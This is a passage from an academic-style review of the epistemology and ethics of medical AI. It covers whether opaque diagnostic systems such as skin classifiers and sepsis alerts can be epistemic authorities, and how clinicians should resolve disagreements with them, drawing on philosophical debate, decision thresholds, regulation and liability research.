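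Chan's rule would let current services use DERM to refer patients, but not to discharge them without human confirmation. A referral counts as co-pilot use because a dermatologist looks at the images and decides. A discharge by DERM alone does not, and the exception for dire straits would rarely apply to a person with a suspicious mole. The rule makes no allowance for a shortage of dermatologists, although a patient may reasonably prefer a quick unexplained answer to one with reasons that arrives months later.

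### Reliability without looking inside

Durán and Jongsma defend opaque systems with a view called computational reliabilism, which Durán first developed with Formanek for computer simulations. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. Most people know nothing about how their retinas work and are still justified in believing what they see. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor is likewise justified in believing an opaque system's result if the system is reliable.

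They first argue that transparency can't serve this purpose. The usual way to make a network interpretable is to run another program that produces a simplified picture of it, such as a heat map or a decision tree. But that program is also an algorithm, and its picture may leave out variables that mattered or group them misleadingly. Checking the picture would take yet another program, which would need checking too, and so on. This is a good argument against treating a heat map as proof of how a network works. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore heat maps, because one that highlights a pen mark gives a doctor reason to look again, even if such maps are sometimes wrong.

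Instead, four indicators are supposed to show that a system is reliable without anyone examining how it works inside. The table pairs each indicator with something that happened with sepsis models.

| Indicator | What people check | An example from sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether results match known solutions and real data | Epic's information sheet gave its first model an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83; Michigan measured 0.63 |
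| Robustness | Whether a result is an artefact of how someone built the model | Changing the rule for dating onset moved a model's AUC by up to 6 points |
| History of use | Whether earlier implementations succeeded or failed | Epic's first model had 170 customers by 2021 |
| Expert knowledge | Whether specialists endorse the system's results | Clinicians confirmed 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated |

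The third row shows how an indicator can mislead. A hospital looking at Epic's customer list in 2020 would have seen a long history of use, but very little of that use had involved anyone checking the results. Durán and Jongsma do stress that reliability can vary between institutions. Their example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

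The definition behind the view also sets a low bar. Roughly, it requires only that a reliable system's next results be more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. A classifier that is right 60% of the time meets that standard when compared with coin tosses that have happened to be right so far. Nobody would call it an authority, so the definition needs a threshold, such as Jäger's requirement that an authority be substantially better placed than the person who relies on it.

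Durán and Jongsma also waver about transparency. They say their view doesn't require it, but then add it as a further indicator of reliability and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. If it were strictly necessary, the opaque systems they want to defend could not be shown to be reliable. Their view is more plausible if they mean that transparency is one more kind of evidence, useful where available.

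Thomas Grote replied to them in 2021 in *Trustworthy medical AI systems need to know when they don't know*. The requirement in his title goes beyond computational reliabilism, because a system that performs excellently on average may still be unreliable for a particular patient, and the doctor can't tell this from the average. COMPOSER comes closer to meeting the requirement by labeling some cases "indeterminate".

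Software updates create a different difficulty, because a program's good record may belong to an earlier version than the one in use. Lithium, by contrast, is the same substance today as in the original trials. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes "update opacity", in which users can't follow how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour.

An update can make a system more accurate but harder to work with. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 typical lesions, and a dermatologist has learned which ten it tends to get wrong. The new version fixes eight of those but makes five new mistakes, so it is right on 93. She now distrusts it on eight lesions it gets right and trusts it on five it gets wrong. Developers could favour updates that add few new mistakes, an approach called update compatibility, or report how each version behaves. Hatherley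 thinks each available remedy has risks or serious limitations.

Doctors still have to decide how to act on a result, even a perfectly reliable one. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Doctors who believe the prediction could still disagree about treatment. Some would give antibiotics immediately, to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also to be safe, because antibiotics have side effects and many of these babies would never develop the infection. Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability can justify believing a result but can't by itself justify acting on it.

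### True beliefs that depend on luck

Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) challenge part of that conclusion in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*. They describe a doctor who uses an opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer is likely to return. The system is very reliable, the doctor has evidence that it is, and its prediction is correct. They argue that the belief he forms from the prediction still isn't knowledge.

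In a textbook example, a man glances at a clock that stopped exactly 12 hours ago and forms a true belief about the time. Most philosophers agree that he doesn't know the time, because his belief is true only by luck. If he had looked ten minutes later, he would have believed the same thing and been wrong. Many explain this with a safety condition: you know something only if your belief couldn't easily have been false.

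A working AI system differs from a stopped clock, but it can still malfunction. The doctor in the example can't check its output, and its opacity hides any sign of a malfunction. Schmidt and colleagues therefore use a version of the condition, which they call Safety*, that takes the doctor's perspective into account. They argue that, from his perspective, his belief could easily have been false, even though he has evidence that the system is reliable. They also appeal to the high stakes.

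A track record can indeed hide the problem they describe. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, except that on one day in 200 a corrupted file reduces it to guessing, and it is right only half the time. Its accuracy over the year is

$$\frac{199}{200} \times 0.95 + \frac{1}{200} \times 0.50 \approx 0.948$$

If a diagnostic system gives half its patients a wrong result on one bad day, its accuracy for the year barely changes, and a doctor who sees only the outputs has no way to tell that day from the others.

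Regular testing could also address this problem, without anyone looking inside the system. A technician could run 20 stored cases with known answers every morning and switch the system off if it got four or more wrong. This would catch more than 99% of the days when the system was malfunctioning and stop a working system on fewer than 2% of mornings. Laboratories do something similar with blood analysers, which few doctors understand either. The test wouldn't catch a dirty lens or a mistyped blood pressure, so someone would still have to check the inputs. With such checks in place, it is much harder to say that the doctor's belief could easily have been false. The problem in this case may therefore be more the lack of checks than the system's opacity.

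It is also unclear how much a doctor needs knowledge in the philosophers' strict sense. Someone holding one ticket in a lottery of a million arguably doesn't *know* that it will lose, but would be foolish to spend money expecting to win. Doctors constantly act on probabilities that fall short of knowledge. A well-founded probability of recurrence is enough to justify an extra scan. But if a prediction leads a woman to refuse or accept chemotherapy, the doctor should want the kind of assurance that Schmidt and colleagues find missing, and should tell her that he doesn't have it.

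### Understanding and the hybrid agent

The arguments so far concern what a doctor may believe from an output, whereas Ferrario and colleagues ask what sort of thing produced it. Drawing on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge and expertise through a person's intellectual abilities and character, they argue that an expert must understand her subject. In Kerasidou and Kerasidou's summary, understanding includes being able to recognise that something is true, appreciate why it matters, and act on it. A classifier does none of this when it outputs "melanoma: 0.93". According to *New Publication*, a notice about the paper from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, AI systems can have at most a weak kind of authority, and only in certain contexts.

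Ferrario and colleagues think the missing understanding can come from the person using the system. They borrow from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that thinking can be spread across people and tools. For example, a ship's crew can work out the ship's position using charts, instruments and observations from several people, although no single member does the whole calculation. They argue that a clinician who successfully "appropriates" an AI system forms a hybrid agent with it, and that this agent can be both an expert and an authority.

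A dermatologist has presumably appropriated a classifier when she knows which lesions it handles badly, how cautiously its makers set its thresholds, and what she can add by touching the mole and asking about its history. Switching the software on isn't enough. In Tschandl and colleagues' experiment, readers who followed falsified probabilities made mistakes they would have avoided alone, so they and the software hardly seem to have formed a single well-functioning agent.

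A hybrid agent made up of a clinician and a classifier is also not automatically more accurate than its parts. Clinicians who could see PanDerm's probabilities were no more accurate than PanDerm alone, so in that test the dermatologist added nothing for a patient who wants only the right label. But patients usually want more than a label, and Jäger's definition allows for authority over other goods, such as understanding. A dermatologist can explain what a melanoma is and answer questions about it, so she and the classifier together could be an authority for the patient in a way that the classifier alone could not.

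The hybrid account works best for people outside the partnership, such as the patient or a GP who receives the dermatologist's report. It helps the dermatologist much less when she thinks a mole is harmless and the classifier has flagged it, because she can't defer to an agent that she is half of.

### Authority in medicine's method

Kerasidou and Kerasidou ask what AI can claim to know, not what kind of agent it is. They rely on *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, in which Popowicz argues that authority lies in a practice of inquiry and that individual experts have it only because they can take part in that practice. On this view, you treat your doctor as an authority because she has skills and evidence that you lack, and because you care about medicine's questions and recognise medicine as a good way of answering them.

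An authority therefore needs more than a store of correct answers. Popowicz contrasts a medical expert with a trivia enthusiast who has memorised a vast number of facts about diseases but couldn't investigate a new case. Popowicz also accepts a form of preemption, but applies it more to reasons and methods than to conclusions. If your doctor tells you that a lack of pain is no evidence that a mole is harmless, you should stop treating it as a reason to think so. But she can't settle which treatment is best for you in the same way, because that depends partly on what you value.

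From here, Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue roughly as follows:

1. Authority in medicine comes from its scientific method.
2. That method forms hypotheses, tests them, and looks for causes. It asks why something is so as well as what is so.
3. Machine learning looks for correlations in large amounts of data, without needing a theory of what produces them.
4. So medical AI doesn't share the method that gives medicine its authority, and it should be one of the doctor's tools.

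They reply to London's lithium example that medicine does contain treatments nobody can explain, but that researchers and clinicians regard these as gaps and try to close them, partly through randomised trials. Following Alvarado, they add that accepting something merely because it works may be reasonable for practical purposes, but the fact that it works isn't an epistemic reason, meaning a reason to think it true.

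The second step describes medicine too selectively. Evidence-based medicine, which Kerasidou and Kerasidou call the main practice in western medicine today, puts randomised trials and meta-analyses at the top of its hierarchy of evidence and reasoning about mechanisms at the bottom. A trial can show that lithium steadies moods without showing how. Doctors then know that the drug causes the effect, but they know much less about why.

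Ordinary prediction scores are a harder case for Kerasidou and Kerasidou. NEWS and the SOFA threshold for sepsis both rest on correlations between patients' scores and how often they deteriorate or die. Medicine has built these correlations into its alarms and even into its definition of sepsis. A nurse who calls a doctor because of a high NEWS score is still working within medical practice. Kerasidou and Kerasidou could reply that a score is only a tool, whose standing comes from the doctors who tested and adopted it. But then a network that passes the same tests can get its standing in the same way.

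Medicine has also started testing AI by its preferred method, the randomised trial. MASAI showed that using the software caused breast screening to find more cancers, whatever correlations the network relies on. The trial couldn't show why a particular mammogram scored 10, just as a drug trial can't show why a particular patient recovered. Popowicz accepts that people who can't evaluate a practice's methods may have to go by its track record, and a trial like MASAI is a far better record than most medical habits have. But radiologists made the decisions in the trial, so any authority it supports belongs to the whole screening service.

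Kerasidou and Kerasidou are more convincing when they say that machine learning yields "contextual laws", which hold only where the data came from. Do and colleagues' sepsis model, for example, did far worse in Berlin than in Boston. Someone who knows why a correlation holds can often predict where it will fail. If you know that a sepsis score rises because a doctor has ordered blood cultures, you can predict, as you couldn't from its accuracy alone, that it will fail for patients whom every doctor has overlooked.

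Causes matter more for treatment than for diagnosis. Doctors can diagnose melanoma from patterns that reliably accompany it, but to choose a dose of fluids they have to know what the dose would do to the patient, and confounding in past records can hide that. The objection from correlation is therefore serious for a system like the AI Clinician, at least until a trial has tested its recommendations, but weak for a skin classifier with good external validation.

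Popowicz's account also implies that a practice can be an authority for one person and not for another, a consequence Kerasidou and Kerasidou don't pursue. Popowicz gives the example of a woman of colour who knows that medicine tends to dismiss what people like her report, and so has less reason to treat it as authoritative. The same should hold for software. The DERM-003 study included nobody with black skin, so it gives a white patient a reason to rely on DERM that it doesn't give a black patient.

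### Instruments, experts or something else

Even if AI isn't an expert, it isn't quite an instrument like a stethoscope either, according to Alvarado's account of AI as an "epistemic technology". As Kerasidou and Kerasidou describe this account, AI is designed for use in inquiry, deals with content such as data and hypotheses, and performs operations on that content, such as prediction and analysis. A stethoscope meets only the first condition, because it carries the sound of a heartbeat to the doctor, who interprets it, whereas a classifier takes an image and returns a conclusion.

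A pocket calculator or a program that adds up SOFA points also seems to meet these criteria, so they don't identify what is new about AI. Ferrario and colleagues propose another distinguishing feature, which is that a learning system isn't fully determined by what its designers knew or intended. For example, nobody chose the filters in PanDerm the way someone chose the points in a SOFA score.

Eloïse Boisseau thinks the comparison between AI and human experts has gone too far. In *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, a talk at the Collège de France, she objects to presenting software as something that makes decisions or issues diagnoses. In a paper in *Synthese* this year (abstract on PhilPeople), she criticises a common argument from analogy. The argument is that patients can't follow a human expert's reasoning and doctors can't follow an AI system's, so both are black boxes and deserve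 the same blind trust.

A good reason to resist that argument is that other dermatologists can usually follow and criticise a dermatologist's reasoning, even when her patient can't, whereas nobody can follow a network's, including the people who built it. A patient who trusts a dermatologist also relies on the examiners, colleagues and journals that have checked the kind of reasoning dermatologists use, and nobody has checked a network's reasoning in that way.

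Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that Boisseau misidentifies the purpose of the analogy. It is meant to establish only that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that AI is an expert. They also suggest that AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Understood that way, the analogy holds even though networks lack beliefs and intentions. But colleagues can check a doctor's reasoning, and they can't check a network's in the same way. The best answer is probably that people can check a network's results more thoroughly than a doctor's, by running it on thousands of cases. Still, good results on common lesions are weak evidence that the network is right about an unusual one, where a colleague could still look for a flaw in a doctor's argument.

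In a 2022 paper in *Synthese*, Duede concludes that deep learning fits neither the category of instrument nor that of expert. It has features of both, but what justifies relying on either doesn't carry over to it. People trust a thermometer partly because they understand how heat expands a liquid, and they trust a consultant partly because of her training and professional reputation. A neural network comes with no comparable theory and has no reputation of its own.

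Some philosophers deny that AI can be trusted, as opposed to relied on. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the common view that trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable, and finds that opaque AI doesn't fit it. A reply, *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that developers can be held responsible for how their systems process information, even when those systems are opaque, and that research done entirely by humans also inevitably leaves some uncertainty about its conclusions. A hospital can hold Epic or Skin Analytics accountable for a product, but not for exactly how a network arrived at its label for a particular mole.

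### What changes how a clinician treats an output

Three doctors could agree about everything measurable in a classifier, including its sensitivity and specificity, the patients in its studies, the mistakes it tends to make, and how often those overlap with their own. One might still call it an authority, another an instrument, and another one half of a hybrid agent. For the same flagged mole, they should all reach the same probability of cancer and the same decision about a biopsy. Their disagreement about the label is verbal, in the sense that settling it would change nothing they do. Hauswald and Ferrario's disagreement about whether an authority needs beliefs seems to be largely verbal in this sense.

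The choice of words could still matter if it made doctors gullible, as Boisseau's complaint about "issuing diagnoses" suggests, but there is little evidence that it does. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians given the same advice were about equally accurate whether they thought it came from a radiologist or from AI.

Other parts of the dispute would change what the doctor does. If she learns the software was updated last week and nobody has retested it, she should rely on it less, whether or not she calls it an authority. The same goes if the studies didn't include her patient's skin type or the site of the lesion, or if the software recommends a treatment supported only by a correlation in old records.

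A medical AI's opacity matters if reasons would help a clinician catch its errors. But if explanations lead her to overturn more correct answers than mistakes, her patients are better off when the system gives none. Experiments suggest that explanations can help or harm.

This test also applies to language models such as o1 and AMIE, which, unlike silent classifiers, can produce fluent reasons for any diagnosis on request. On Popowicz's account, that might bring them closer to authority, since they can output statements about what counts as good evidence. But their explanations may not describe how they reached the diagnosis, and can be persuasive even when it is wrong. A doctor can check whether the facts cited are true of the patient and whether they support the diagnosis. If they do, she has her own grounds for believing it and no longer has to rely on the system's authority.

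## Who decides when clinician and AI disagree

After a doctor decides how far to believe an AI system, she and her patient still have to choose what to do. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, points out that this choice has to take into account what matters to the patient as well as the facts. Holm imagines a patient, Hannah, who would find one treatment very bad because it would end an activity she cares about. The doctor can't learn this from a prediction of how well the treatment works, even if the prediction is accurate.

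A rule that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published in 1975 shows how the two kinds of premise fit together. Treat the patient if

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

where $p$ is the probability that she has the disease, $B$ is the benefit of treating someone who has it, and $C$ is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. A classifier might be an authority on $p$. It has no special standing on $B$ and $C$, which depend partly on how the patient feels about scars, side effects or dying.

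A clinician and an AI can disagree about a diagnosis but still support the same decision. Suppose a patient considers a missed melanoma 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. She should have a biopsy if the chance of melanoma is above 1/51, or about 2%. If her dermatologist puts the chance at 6% and a classifier puts it at 49%, both estimates are above that threshold, so nobody has to settle which is right before taking the biopsy.

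### What a patient can ask for

Bjerring and Busch argue that deferring to an opaque system conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together, because the doctor cannot explain the system's conclusions. In their example, a very accurate network gives a patient, Mary, a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. When she asks why her risk is so high, the doctor can only tell her that the network is usually right. In another version, the network ranks removing both breasts above chemotherapy and hormone treatment. Mary strongly prefers one of the lower-ranked treatments and wants to know why it ranked so low. Bjerring and Busch see no great conflict over the patient's values, because the doctor can still discuss them with her and look for a treatment that suits them.

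Holm agrees that Mary is owed more than a report of the network's accuracy, but only for decisions that doctor and patient should share. For some other medical decisions, validated accuracy may be enough. Gerdes argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation can supply part of the explanation patients need to make their own choices.

Mary can learn much of what she needs to know from validation, including how women like her have fared on each treatment and how often the network's predictions have been wrong. A list of the variables behind the ranking wouldn't help her decide whether a better chance of survival is worth losing both breasts. But if the network ranked her preferred treatment lower because of an out-of-date entry in her record, she and the doctor would need to know the basis for the ranking to find the error. Opacity may therefore limit Mary's ability to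 choose less than it limits her chance of correcting a mistake about herself.

In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall raised a different objection, about the values that designers build into recommendations. Her example was Watson for Oncology, a now discontinued IBM system that sorted cancer treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by how long patients survived without disease. A patient who would give up some months of life to avoid gruelling treatment might find her best option near the bottom, and she and her doctor might not realise that the ranking reflected a value judgement. McDougall thought it was too late to bring in the patient's values once the list existed, so she wanted "value-flexible" systems that would rank treatments by each patient's priorities.

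Ezio Di Nucci replied that McDougall had confused AI with machine learning, overlooked how machine learning could personalise treatment, and failed to distinguish advice from decisions. Debrabander and Mertes later revisited the exchange in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (2021). Di Nucci is right that a ranked list doesn't make the decision. But advice can still influence decisions, as it did when readers in Tschandl and colleagues' experiment followed falsified probabilities. The values behind a ranking therefore matter even if the doctor is free to ignore it.

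McDougall's objection also applies to diagnosis, because choosing a threshold involves a value judgment. The thresholds for DERM and for Michigan's sepsis alerts each set a balance between missed disease and needless care, and a patient might have chosen a different balance. A system that reports a probability leaves more of that choice to the doctor and patient than one that reports only "malignant" or "benign".

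In *The Deception of Certainty*, Funer (2022) argues that a doctor's expertise enables her to give advice, but the advice is legitimate only because the patient can question her reasons. If an opaque system contradicts her and she still disagrees after checking her work, Funer calls the result an "epistemic stalemate", because she can't weigh her reasons against the system's record of accuracy. If she adopts its output, she loses her authority on that question, because her training doesn't help her interpret the output. Funer thinks she can't take responsibility for it either.

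Funer also opposes handing the problem to the patient. Lorenzini, Ossa and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence and the doctor-patient relationship*, suggest that AI may be changing a two-party relationship into something else, and other writers describe a triad of patient, doctor and machine. Funer objects that a patient, who is often ill and frightened, can't resolve a conflict that the doctor couldn't. Funer would allow opaque systems for narrowly medical questions, but would demand more insight into how they work as the decision becomes more serious and depends more on values.

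That sliding scale is sensible, but "stalemate" overstates the problem. A hospital that has recorded past disagreements can estimate how often each side was right, and a doctor can use that estimate without knowing how the system reached its answer. Doctors also pass on pathology reports they couldn't have written themselves. Funer could reply that somebody can question the pathologist. Still, a doctor keeps most of the authority her patient relies on if she can explain what a result means, how far to trust it and what she saw for herself.

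### Defer, overrule or ask another doctor

Pozzi and colleagues distinguish three rules for handling a disagreement. Under the deference rule, the clinician follows the system on the grounds that it is more accurate. Under the overruling rule, the human has the final say. This keeps a responsible person in charge but doesn't specify when she should overrule the system, so a doctor who simply dislikes algorithms could reject a good one. Pozzi and colleagues found few documented cases of a human overruling a medical AI that was right, so they use the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, in which staff overrode a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured.

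The remaining rule comes from Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. When two doctors disagree, each can give reasons and either can change her mind. Software doesn't respond to reasons, so the doctor in charge has to justify her decision against an output that she can't change by argument and would be irresponsible to ignore. She also can't keep adjusting the software's settings until the output matches her opinion, because it would then no longer be a check on her judgment. Kempt and Nagel argue that tools for making a network more interpretable don't fully solve this, because the doctor has to read her own assumptions into what they display.

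Under a proposed "rule of disagreement", software can serve as a second opinion only when it agrees with the doctor. If it contradicts her diagnosis, she must ask another doctor. The rule's proponents compare the software to a colleague with an excellent record who gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before the two can discuss it. They argue that the doctor shouldn't simply adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer answer for it. The rule saves a second doctor's time whenever the software agrees, and it keeps a person responsible for every final diagnosis.

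In a 2022 commentary, Benjamin Lang asked whether doctors who request a second opinion do exchange reasons in this way. If a busy consultant usually just replies "looks benign", she too is giving a verdict without reasons, and differs less from software than Kempt and Nagel suggest. They could answer that the consultant would explain herself if asked. That matters for responsibility, but it helps the patient only if someone asks.

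Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand, who wrote the 2026 paper with Pozzi, objected in another 2022 commentary that a doctor should have to justify agreeing with the software as well as disagreeing with it, because nobody knows in advance who is right. Kempt and Nagel's rule gives her no reason to look again at a case when she and the software agree on a wrong answer.

### A clot in the lung

Pozzi and colleagues test the rules on their imagined 75-year-old man with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The AI system, PE-TER, recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr Parker would rather monitor him. Up to 30% of people with an acute clot in the lung die without treatment. But clots in the smallest arteries may not always need treatment, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

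- If Dr Parker defers, she drops what she learned at the bedside, including the patient's bad experience with blood thinners. PE-TER may have compared him with thousands of similar patients, but it hasn't heard him describe that experience.
- If she overrules PE-TER, she may miss a good reason to reconsider. The recommendation might have led her to a short course of blood thinners, which she hadn't planned.
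- If she calls another doctor, treatment may come too late. The other doctor might also suggest a third option, such as a drug that dissolves clots, and leave her with more disagreement than before.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every case, and that doctors should first work out what kind of disagreement they have. The table applies their three kinds of disagreement to Dr Parker's patient and gives a suitable response to each.

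| What they disagree about | In this case | A suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | PE-TER has the scan; Dr Parker has also seen and heard the patient | Add the missing information, or repeat the test |
| How to weigh the risks | Both know about the earlier bleeding but may give it different weight | Compare the likely harm from bleeding with that from the clot |
| What matters | One option guards against the clot and the other against bleeding | Ask the patient which risk he would rather take |

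The last row is especially useful because PE-TER's and Dr Parker's positions could both be cautious. Greater accuracy would not settle whether to worry more about the clot or the bleeding. Pozzi and colleagues add that Dr Parker should be open with the patient about the diagnosis and monitor him carefully, duties she could easily overlook if she treats the disagreement as settled.

Sorting disagreements in this way requires information that an opaque system may not provide. If PE-TER outputs only "full dose", Dr Parker can't tell whether it lacked the patient's history of bleeding or had it and gave it little weight. Pozzi and colleagues recognise that a system becomes harder to follow as it draws on more kinds of evidence. Makers could help a great deal by listing the information a system received, which is possible even when nobody can explain how the system used it.

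Their preference for a middle course also needs care. A short course of blood thinners may be a good compromise for this patient, but compromises aren't safer in general. A dose too weak to treat a dangerous clot but strong enough to cause bleeding could be worse than either original plan. Dr Parker has to choose a treatment even if she remains undecided about who is right, since waiting is itself one of the options.

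### A mole and a sepsis alert

A doctor and patient can usually get better evidence about a suspicious mole before anything irreversible happens. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 lesions, 200 of them cancerous. The AI has 87% sensitivity and 77% specificity, and the doctor has 80% and 74%. The table assumes that the AI's and the doctors' errors are independent and that any other doctor is as accurate as the first.

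| Rule when they disagree | Cancers sent for biopsy, out of 200 | Harmless lesions sent for biopsy, out of 800 | Lesions another doctor must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor overrules the AI | 160 | 208 | 0 |
| Doctor defers to the AI | 174 | 184 | 0 |
| Another doctor decides | 184 | 125 | 352 |
| Biopsy if either suspects cancer | 195 | 344 | 0 |

Here, Kempt and Nagel's rule catches more cancers than deferring does, with fewer needless biopsies, but another doctor has to look at more than a third of the lesions. The figures somewhat overstate the rule's benefit because doctors with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

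Taking a biopsy whenever either the doctor or the AI is suspicious catches 11 more cancers than asking another doctor, but it also leads to 219 more biopsies of harmless lesions, or about 20 for each extra cancer. A patient who considers a missed melanoma 50 times as bad as a needless biopsy should prefer that rule. A clinic with a long queue for biopsies might reasonably choose to ask another doctor instead. Under either rule, the doctor can safely be given more freedom to overrule the AI when she suspects cancer than when she wants to dismiss its warning.

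Agreement is less reassuring if the doctor's verdict is mostly a noisy copy of the AI's. In the version of the example where her verdict adds no information, the two disagree on only about 77 lesions, so the rule of disagreement creates little extra work. But they both clear about 24 cancers, compared with five when their errors are independent, and the rule sends none of those for another look. When DERM discharges patients autonomously, no doctor has given an opinion, so the rule doesn't apply.

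A doctor who disagrees with a sepsis alert has less time than one who disagrees about a skin lesion, and has no test like a biopsy. Even blood cultures can take a day or more. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 guidelines recommend giving antibiotics within an hour if the patient is in shock or very likely has sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, doctors can investigate for up to three hours and treat if they are still concerned. They can use some of that time for a fresh examination, a lactate test or a second opinion if the patient is stable, but usually not if the patient's blood pressure is falling.

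Pauker and Kassirer's rule helps explain the difference. If prompt antibiotics lower a septic patient's risk of death by four percentage points, and a needless course does harm equivalent to raising that risk by half a point, the threshold for treating is 0.5/4.5, or about an 11% chance of sepsis. Among patients whose TREWS alerts clinicians dismissed, about one in eight had sepsis, which is close to that threshold. A clinician who dismisses an alert may therefore be right about the diagnosis and still face a close decision about treatment, which is a good reason to examine the patient again within the hour. If the patient were in shock and prompt treatment lowered her risk by 12 points, the threshold would fall to 4%, and the doctor should probably treat her while still doubting the alert.

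### Who answers for the decision

Regulators and professional bodies mostly insist that a human be able to intervene, without specifying when they should. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act also requires hospitals to assign this oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority, but it doesn't require those staff to check every output.

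These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. Most diagnostic software will count as high-risk because an outside body has to approve it as a device. An amending law took effect in July 2026, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new starting date for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission also proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply to them directly. The Act doesn't cover hospitals in England, where DERM is used.

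In the United States, decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption for software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Skin classifiers still count as devices because they analyse images. Continuous sepsis monitors can also count as devices, as the clearance of Bayesian Health's product in April 2026 shows. These rules apply to companies and don't settle whose judgement a doctor should follow.

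Professional guidance puts the responsibility on doctors. The American Medical Association's 2024 principles, quoted by Pozzi and colleagues, call, with few exceptions, for a human who can intervene or override an AI model. Under the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance, clinicians should also be able to override AI decisions. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, went further by advising doctors to be ready to explain why they followed an AI recommendation and to document why they departed from one. This is close to the symmetrical burden of proof that Jongsma and Sand wanted.

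Doctors may not have the skills to meet that burden. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* (Schuitmaker, Drogt and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 58 articles and found that guidance on the specific skills doctors need remains ambiguous. The articles differed on whether doctors are equipped to monitor AI and on how much of its workings they need to understand.

When a harmed patient sues, a US court will generally ask whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonable doctor would have given. Few courts have yet applied this test to diagnostic AI. In 2019, Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that the test encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, because doctors risk liability if they follow unusual advice and harm a patient. Doctors who did this would lose the benefit of AI when it improves on standard care.

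Experiments with mock jurors suggest that an AI's advice can affect whether a doctor is held liable. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice, after which the patient came to harm. Accepting the advice protected the doctor when the AI recommended standard care, but rejecting it gave no similar protection when the AI recommended something unusual. In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if an AI had flagged it than if the AI had missed it too. Verdicts on written scenarios may not match those of real juries, which hear expert witnesses and deliberate together.

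European law is shifting some of the risk towards manufacturers. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, but a new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect too hard for the injured person to prove. The directive helps a patient whose doctor followed a faulty system, but it does little for a doctor who wrongly overruled a sound one, because the mistake was the doctor's and not the product's.

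If Bernstein and colleagues' result holds in real courts, doctors will have a reason to defer to the AI even when they shouldn't. Clinicians at the TREWS hospitals were usually right when they dismissed an alert, but after a death, a jury would see only the one they got wrong, with a time-stamped warning in the record. Hospitals could counter this by recording why a doctor dismissed an alert and how often such alerts are false. In some of Bernstein and colleagues' comparisons, telling participants the AI's error rates made them more lenient towards the radiologist.
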